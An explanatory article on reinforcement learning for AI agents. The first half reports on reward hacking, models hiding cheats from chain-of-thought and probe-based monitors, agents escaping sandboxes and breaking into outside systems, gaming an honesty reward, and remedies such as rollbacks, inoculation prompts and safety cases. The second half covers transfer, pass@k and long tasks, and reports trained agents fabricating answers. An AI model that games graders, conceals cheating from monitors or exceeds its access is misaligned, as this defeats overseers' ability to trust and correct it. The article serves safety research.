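Penalising actions is safer than penalising reasoning. A model can stop mentioning an exploit in its reasoning and still carry it out, but it can't rewrite a test file without running a command to do it. OpenAI's September guidelines, as described in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, therefore recommend graders that penalise exploits without access to the chain of thought. For the same reason, Anthropic treated its accidental training on chains of thought as a serious fault.

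The behaviour of the agents behind the Hugging Face breach fits this reasoning. They sometimes tried to erase or alter outputs that the automated grader might read, but OpenAI found that they were very explicit about these attempts in their chains of thought. Agents would behave this way if they had learned to hide cheating only from whatever affects their score. However, OpenAI found the attempts by searching chains of thought, so it would have missed any that the agents didn't write about.

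A model's chain of thought can leave out its cheating even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. In one experiment by Golechha and colleagues, Olmo 32B cheated without mentioning it in its chain of thought, although they had penalised it only for drifting from its starting point.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it built a classifier to detect when models probe or escape their sandboxes. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it, but doesn't explain how. Some of these environments still needed a manual review at the end of August.

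OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes regular checks of a model's *monitorability*, meaning how reliably a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed industry-wide limits on capability. They suggest that the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability, but leave open who would enforce the limits.

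### Undoing three days of training

Developers can also use monitoring to decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their instructions, but the model had started writing these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

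Returning to an earlier checkpoint is cleaner than trying to train a habit away, since a penalty for notes to the reviewer might only have taught the model to write subtler ones. But it discards the training done since that checkpoint, and the loss grows every day the problem goes unnoticed. Anthropic found the cheating in Claude Sonnet 3.7 so late that returning to a clean checkpoint would have meant losing much of the run.

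A rollback also leaves in place everything the model learned before the checkpoint. The finished Mythos Preview still cheated on more than a third of Anthropic's impossible coding tasks. Some cheating is also harder to spot than the notes were. The agent that copied the hidden software library handed in code that looked correct, and OpenAI discovered the copying only when it reviewed old transcripts.

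### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Developers who use inoculation prompting assume that some cheating will be rewarded anyway. During training, they add a line to the model's instructions such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", one of the prompts used in *Shallow Beliefs*. Rewarding a cheat that breaks instructions may make the model more disobedient in general, but with this line, the cheat follows instructions. Developers remove the line after training and hope that the model has learned nothing worse than the exploit.

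In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, models trained this way still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned, and no other remedy tested was as reliable. *Shallow Beliefs* repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models trained without the extra line learned to cheat almost every time and became more misaligned. Those trained with it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Some of those models had become only slightly misaligned to begin with, which left little to prevent.

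The prompt is easy to add, but it can make a model learn to cheat sooner, and it has to be present during the training that rewards the cheating. A developer might prefer a model that stays protected in later training without the prompt, even when someone else does the training. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to achieve this by training a model, before any reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their environments.

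Models trained on the documents came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but this didn't protect them from misalignment. After learning to cheat, the four models trained on the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The five trained without the documents or any inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, all four would score higher than all five only once in 126 times. One test accounts for much of the misalignment that appeared before reinforcement learning, but the gap remains when that test is left out. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment, which the documents were supposed to break.

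A model trained with inoculation prompting still exploits faulty tests. The method may also do little about reward-seeking. It is meant to limit damage to a model's general character, but Hacker-Opus mostly behaved well and was dangerous mainly when it saw a grader. The tests in *Shallow Beliefs* didn't measure reward-seeking, and a training prompt that makes passing the task's tests the only goal could plausibly increase it.

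### Rewarding good behaviour

A developer can also train directly for the behaviour it wants. OpenAI is adding alignment reward models to the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. These reward models score attempts for unsafe or dishonest behaviour. OpenAI is also adding pretraining material on the risks of destructive actions and unauthorised access, and expanding the training that rewards models for being honest about their actions and failures. Anthropic reports that mixing alignment environments into training can substantially reduce cheating and reward-seeking.

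These rewards work only if the grader can tell cheating from honest work. Suppose cheating always passes a task and earns 1, while honest work passes with probability s. An alignment grader subtracts a penalty k from each attempt it flags, and it flags a share d of the cheats and a share f of the honest attempts. Cheating then earns 1 − dk on average and honest work earns s − fk, so honest work pays better only if

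k > (1 − s) / (d − f)

Suppose a passing attempt earns a reward of 1, and honest attempts at a hard task pass 3% of the time. If the grader catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest attempts, the penalty must exceed about 1.08 for cheating to earn less than honest work, which still earns nearly 0.03 on average. If the grader catches half of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, the penalty must exceed about 2.02. Honest work then earns slightly less than 0 on average, so an agent would do better to submit nothing. The calculation assumes that the share of cheats caught is fixed, but training reinforces the cheats that the grader misses, so that share will tend to fall.

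Models can game an alignment reward like any other, as Mythos Preview's disclaimers show. The reward can also teach a model to be honest mainly when the model expects honesty to score well. Højmark and colleagues found this tendency in a late o3 checkpoint.

Instructions given at the time of use can restrain a model without changing what it has learned. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and software from its public products cut the rate at which models attacked outside infrastructure in hacking tests more than 100-fold. This protects customers with little effort, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without that system prompt or software.

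### Penalising shortcuts inside the model

A developer can try to detect cheating by reading a model's internal activity instead of what it writes. In April 2026, *From Rebound to Remedy* used this approach to change the reward. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences, one describing a shortcut and the other describing the same job done properly. They recorded the model's internal activity for 60 of the pairs and averaged the differences to get a "shortcut direction", then confirmed that it worked on the other 20. None of the sentences involved programming, but the direction separated cheating from honest attempts on coding problems very well.

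Each attempt then gets a score z for how far its internal activity lies along this direction compared with the other attempts in its group. If z is above 0, the reward becomes

reward × (1 − α × S(z)), where S(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The setting α controls how strong the penalty is. For positive z, S(z) lies between 0.5 and 1, so with α = 1 a cheat can keep up to half of its reward. With α = 2, its reward is zero or negative, so it does worse than a failed attempt. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 reduced Phi-4-mini's cheating from 84% to 24.9% of attempts, and why raising it further made little difference.

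| Phi-4-mini, trained with access to the tests | Cheating rate | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Penalty from a language model acting as judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Penalty from the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 12.0% |

A model trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% of the problems, so the penalty recovered most of the lost ability. The penalty did little harm when there was nothing to exploit. But an ordinary judge achieved most of the reduction in cheating, and according to the paper, preventing a model from editing its tests at all is simpler.

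The method can also train a model to hide its cheating. Because z compares attempts within a group, several attempts will usually score below average even when all eight cheat. These keep their full reward, so training favours the cheats that show up least along the shortcut direction. The researchers confirmed that ordinary training, with or without cheating, leaves the direction almost unchanged. They didn't check this for models trained with the penalty, where changing the direction could increase reward.

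### Safety cases before training continues

Since every remedy misses something, developers also need a way to decide whether a training run should go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models had reached the internet during training. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of those other industries.

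According to The Indian Express, the guidelines call for people and AI agents to check the training data, and for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Developers would also set thresholds that block a run, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. A serious alert would pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

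The thresholds will matter most, because they determine when evidence of cheating has consequences. OpenAI announced in August that it would distinguish between problems that require immediate containment, those to correct during the run, and those to correct before the next run. The August report doesn't specify how much cheating would trigger each response.

In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development. The company acknowledges that this slows its releases. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

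It is difficult to prove that training did not reward cheating, even for a company that wants to know. If auditors read 10,000 randomly chosen attempts and find no rewarded cheats, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A run of a million attempts could still contain up to about 300 rewarded cheats, or more if the auditors failed to recognise some of the cheats they read. Automated monitors can check every attempt, but the safety case then depends on how many cheats they miss.

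Apollo Research, an outside assessor, will soon have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim it will test is that training did not incentivise "subversion", meaning covert action against the developer's intentions. OpenAI has already reported that its training rewarded an agent for breaking into the environment that held a hidden library, so the answer may depend on whether Apollo counts that as subversion. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it gives Apollo less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

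## What this training improves and what it does not

Preventing cheating makes the scores meaningful, but developers also want agents to get better at work they haven't practised. Graded training reliably improves agents on tasks like the ones they trained on. They usually improve much less on other kinds of work, and some get worse at it.

### Transfer between environments

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested whether practice in a sandbox teaches skills that are useful beyond programming. They trained the same model in two ways on ordinary reading tasks, based on sources such as encyclopedias, fiction and news. In one, the model wrote an answer without using a sandbox. In the other, which they call LLM-in-Sandbox-RL, the source text was in files, sometimes among irrelevant ones, and the agent had to find what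 it needed with a command line and a file editor.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model. The model had a sandbox in every test. The last two columns show results for versions trained in a sandbox on mathematics problems or software repair instead of reading tasks.

| Test subject | Before training | Reading, no sandbox | Reading, sandbox | Maths, sandbox | Software, sandbox |
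|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 33.1 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 36.5 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 21.2 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 50.4 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 47.8 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Software repair | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 17.4 |

Sandbox training on the reading tasks raised the average score across the six subjects other than software repair by 10 points, while training without a sandbox raised it by 2.4. Much of the difference comes from the model learning to use the sandbox at all. Before training, it did better at mathematics without a sandbox (46.0) than with one. It also took about 24 turns per task, most of which achieved little, compared with 7 after training. When Cheng and colleagues tested the trained model without a sandbox,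 its average was only 1.5 points higher than before. A larger coding model that already used the sandbox well gained 2.3 points on average with the sandbox, nearly all of it on long documents.

In the table, training on mathematics improved every subject, while training on software repair hardly changed the average of the other six. This is surprising because one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) also reports strong positive transfer from mathematics, code and science environments, and attributes this to the large amount of pretraining text on these subjects. It adds that training only on very hard problems can make a model much worse at simpler, related ones.

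The founder may still be right about frontier models. The model in this experiment had a sandbox for the mathematics problems, so it also practised running code. And a model that repairs only 11% of bugs has few successes to learn from in software tasks, whereas a frontier model has many.

Transfer is weaker when the environments themselves differ. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on one of five environments at a time and tested them on the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 41 points on the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points on the others. The smaller model improved by 51 and 3.3 points.

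These averages hide large differences between pairs of environments. Training on the search engine raised the larger model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent learned to search for a few key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training on the grid world lowered the shop score to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on that list.

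Within one environment, skills learned on easy tasks carried over well to harder ones. After training only on easy shopping tasks, the same model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a text adventure game. Training on a version with few objects improved performance by 48% on a version with four times as many, as much as training on the harder version directly.

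Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that training can also weaken abilities a model already has. In their early experiments, scores on unseen environments fell as scores on the training environment rose. This conflicts with the small average gains that Xi and colleagues measured. One possible reason is that the Meta team first gave its 8-billion-parameter model some training on several of the test environments, so its scores there had further to fall.

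The Meta team also examined which training environments do the least damage to performance in other environments. Realism mattered less than how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning a task needs. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than a simulated household did, although the household looks much more like a laboratory. The study used only four environments, so this pattern could be a coincidence, but the team then added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, without changing the tasks, and this consistently improved scores in other environments. A developer who pays hundreds of thousands of dollars for a faithful copy of a product therefore should not assume that the realism will help the agent with anything other than that product.

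Training on many environments together is the obvious remedy, and it works up to a point. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on the five environments one after another, it kept most of what it had learned earlier and performed about as well as a model trained on all five at once. Jiaxin Zhang's *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) reports that the average score in the *Agent-World* project roughly doubled as the number of environments grew from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off.

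### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model whose test score rises from 30% to 60% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to distinguish the two by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

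Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each at least once in 256 attempts. Training then raises its success rate to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 25%, but its average score with 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50% because it can now solve only one of the two problems.

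Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reported that models trained with verifiable rewards did better on the first attempt, but that with enough attempts the untrained models caught up and sometimes overtook them. On this view, training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but causes it to lose some rare ones.

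This is to be expected, because in reinforcement learning a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a way around this on five models. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. They picked 20 of these, had a stronger model write out solutions, and trained the weaker model to imitate them. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning.

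Reinforcement learning with the teacher raised the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore raise the limit on what a model can solve, but the new ideas seem to have come from the teacher, so the result supports Yue and colleagues' claim about ordinary reinforcement learning more than it contradicts it.

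Other researchers argue that the ordinary method can create new abilities by combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) holds that training makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do, which makes long chains of those steps possible for the first time. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any experiment to detect. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 90% per step, it solves the 20-step problem about 12% of the time, without having learned any new step.

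Agents' tasks often consist of such chains, so Zhai, Shao and colleagues (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026) repeated the test with a model that could search a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. The researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning and another by imitation of worked examples, using the same 200 questions for both. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each copy solved at least once in 64 attempts.

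| Type of problem | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when a task requires steps that build on one another. The trained agent solved five sequential questions that the original could not and failed one that the original could solve. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The advantage over imitation is more convincing, since reinforcement learning solved nine questions that imitation missed and missed only one that imitation solved. Their analysis of the mechanism also makes the gain seem less like a new ability, because the trained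 agent mainly favored strategies the original already had and made better use of the information it found.

In the most recent experiment, from October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on 120 competition problems. Training raised its single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token.

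This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet the success rate rose to 18.4%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to do the same accounted for a good part of the gain, raising its success rate to 13.2%.

The untrained model could evidently write nearly all of a correct solution, but it couldn't have found the missing 4% by relying more heavily on its own probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues made it favour the solutions to which it already gave the highest probability, it did no better on these problems. When they used its own top choice at the points of disagreement, it reached only 14.7%. The borrowed tokens also affected much more of the solution than their number suggests, because everything the untrained model wrote afterwards built on them, and its solutions became nearly twice as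 long.

The mixture also solved more problems than the trained model when both had 256 attempts (67.5% compared with 61.4%). That fits the claim that training makes a model's attempts less varied. The mixture is impractical because it runs both models at every step, but the result suggests that developers could keep the gain in reliability while losing fewer rare solutions.

For small models on mathematics problems, most of the evidence suggests that this training makes existing abilities more reliable rather than adding new ones. It doesn't settle the question for frontier models, which are trained on far more tasks for far longer. The distinction also matters less to users than the dispute over it suggests. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants one working patch, and an agent that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use to them unless they can tell which attempt worked.

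### How much a score can teach

Information theory sets a limit on what an agent can learn from its scores. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a task has a pass rate of p, learning whether an attempt passed gives on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail score carries the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when the agent passes 50% of the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% and 0.14 bits at 2%, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. It doesn't depend on the length of the attempt, so an agent that works for six hours on a task it passes 2% of the time gets the same 0.14 bits as one that works for a minute. At $7.50 per attempt, the figure Mechanize assumes, a bit costs at least $7.50 at a pass rate of 50% and about $53 at 2%.

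Pretraining gives a model far more information to learn from than reinforcement learning does. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 can carry up to 16 bits. Real text is predictable, so its tokens carry much less, but even at 2 bits each, 10,000 tokens carry 20,000 bits. A reinforcement learning attempt of the same length ends with a pass-or-fail score, which carries at most 1 bit.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model only between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

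Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate how much more training improves performance. Reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 times as much training compute to produce the same gain as letting a model reason 100 times as much when it answers. Developers could afford such increases at first because they started with very little training compute, but Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of each use.

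Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the factor of 10,000 rests on little data about how reinforcement learning scales. It also argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, so an expensive way of using a model may not stay expensive for long.

The scaling claim also doesn't follow from the information argument alone. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining, it would be inefficient from the start, but each further tenfold increase in compute could still bring the same improvement. Returns would diminish only if the information gained per hour fell as training went on. That could well happen, since attempts tend to get longer and pass rates drift away from 50%, but a developer can offset some of the decline by choosing new tasks.

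Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining text concerns names, dates and turns of phrase, while a score indicates whether the model's whole approach worked. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one opening word produced about a third of the improvement, which suggests that a small amount of learning can improve a model a lot. If the model already has most of the ability, a few bits may be enough to bring it out.

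This training is an inefficient way to teach a model new facts. Learning from scores which of 1,000 equally likely function names is correct takes about 10 bits of information, or at least 70 attempts at a pass rate of 2%. An agent can read the name in the library's documentation during an attempt, but the training update leaves out the sandbox's output, so the model doesn't learn to predict that text. The model can more efficiently learn the habit of looking in the documentation. This limit fits the view that the training mostly selects and strengthens what a model can already do.

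Scores with more levels provide somewhat more information. A count of how many of 20 checks passed could carry up to 4.4 bits, and scoring individual steps could carry more. Both are still tiny amounts compared with the information in pretraining.

### Long tasks

The tasks that developers most want agents to handle, such as building a feature over several days, are the hardest to train on, partly because each attempt takes so long. A group of 64 attempts at an eight-hour task occupies sandboxes for 512 hours, and at a pass rate of 2%, the pass/fail results provide about 9 bits of information in total.

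Feedback also arrives slowly. If a run needs 500 updates and each waits for attempts that last ten minutes, the total wait is three and a half days. If the attempts last eight hours, it is more than five months. Asynchronous training avoids much of this waiting, but the model then learns from older attempts.

Pass rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting each hour of work right, and any mistake ruins the result. It completes an eight-hour task 17% of the time and a forty-hour task about once in 7,500 attempts. More than 99% of groups of 64 attempts at the forty-hour task contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. Developers can break the task into parts or start the agent from a half-finished state, but someone has to build and check a grader for each part.

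A long task can also produce more text than a model can take in at once. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes one way to handle this, in which the model replaces its earlier tool results with a summary when the agent's history passes 80,000 tokens. If the agent runs out of turns, it discards everything and starts again from the question. The agent's success then depends partly on how well it summarises, which it also has to learn from the final score.

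Many valuable results have no test that a program can run. Jiaxin Zhang points out that the easier an environment is to grade, the harder it tends to be to write good tasks for. Anyone can ask an agent to explain why a website went down, but a grader can't easily tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds plausible. A developer can ask a language model to judge, but such judges have weaknesses. For some work, the result also comes too late to use for grading. Developers may learn whether a program's design was sensible only when other people have to change it a year later.

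Even where a grader works, the simulated software may not behave like the original. Real services require passwords, limit how many requests a user can make, and change their data formats without warning. Jiaxin Zhang considers this problem largely unsolved. Most simulations also stay unchanged until the agent acts, whereas in a real office new emails arrive and colleagues edit the same file in the meantime.

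Meituan tested its model on two benchmarks in their usual form, then again with ambiguous user requests and tools that sometimes failed or returned incomplete results, to measure how much these imperfections can matter.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained in clean environments | Trained in imperfect environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with imperfections | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
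| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with imperfections | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

The model trained in clean environments lost more than half its VitaBench score when the test included imperfections. On τ²-bench, that training raised the score by 8.3 points in the clean test but only 3.4 in the imperfect one. Training with imperfections recovered part of the loss without lowering the ordinary scores. But Meituan designed the imperfections itself, so the model practised on the same general kinds of problems as those in the test, while real software will also fail in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

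### From graded tasks to real work

Developers often report how much an agent improves on tasks resembling its training set, which is the easiest number to raise. In *Endless Terminals*, agents improved strongly on generated command-line tasks, but their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a human-written benchmark, stayed low unless the model had first learned from examples. Jiaxin Zhang, who highlights this result, also notes that few projects check closely whether their generated tasks resemble the benchmark they report. If some of the tasks do, even the gain on the benchmark may partly reflect practice on near-copies.

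A benchmark written by people is still a set of graded tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta write that agents that rank high on popular leaderboards can give users a poor experience, and cite studies that found sizeable gaps between benchmark results and performance on office tasks. Those studies date from 2023 to 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since. The reasons for the gap remain, because a grader still rewards only what it checks.

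Graders often don't measure wasted effort. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) found that training agents to answer questions with tools made them increasingly call tools they didn't need. An unnecessary search doesn't lower the score, but the user has to wait and pay for it. Penalising tool calls tends to make agents avoid useful ones as well. The researchers instead had the model try each question with and without tools during training, and used the comparison to teach it when tools were needed. Tool calls fell by 18% and accuracy rose by 1.85 points.

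Trained agents can also be overconfident. Xi and colleagues classified their agents' failures and found that in every environment, more than 10% involved confirmation bias, where the agent settled on an answer and stopped checking it. On the search tasks, 23.8% of failures involved guessing or making something up, even for agents trained on those tasks. The usual reward does not discourage this, although a wrong answer is usually worse for a user than "I couldn't find it", because the error takes work to discover.

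Meituan's results are unusually informative about how much reinforcement learning helps, because they include scores from before that stage. The progress of commercial models doesn't show this, since developers change many things between one model and the next. On τ²-bench, Meituan's model had already reached most of its final score before reinforcement learning, partly because it had learned from synthetic examples of agents at work. Meituan found that improving those examples raised the number of τ²-bench tasks the model could solve within several attempts. Reinforcement learning helped much more on VitaBench, where it nearly tripled the score from 10%.

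The studies by Cheng, Xi, Liu and their colleagues all measure transfer by testing agents on other benchmarks, where success is still determined by a program. Measuring usefulness would take a different kind of experiment. A developer could give two similar groups of employees the same agent, one group using the version from before reinforcement learning and the other the version from after, without telling them which they had. It could then compare how much work each group finished and how much of that work later needed correcting.
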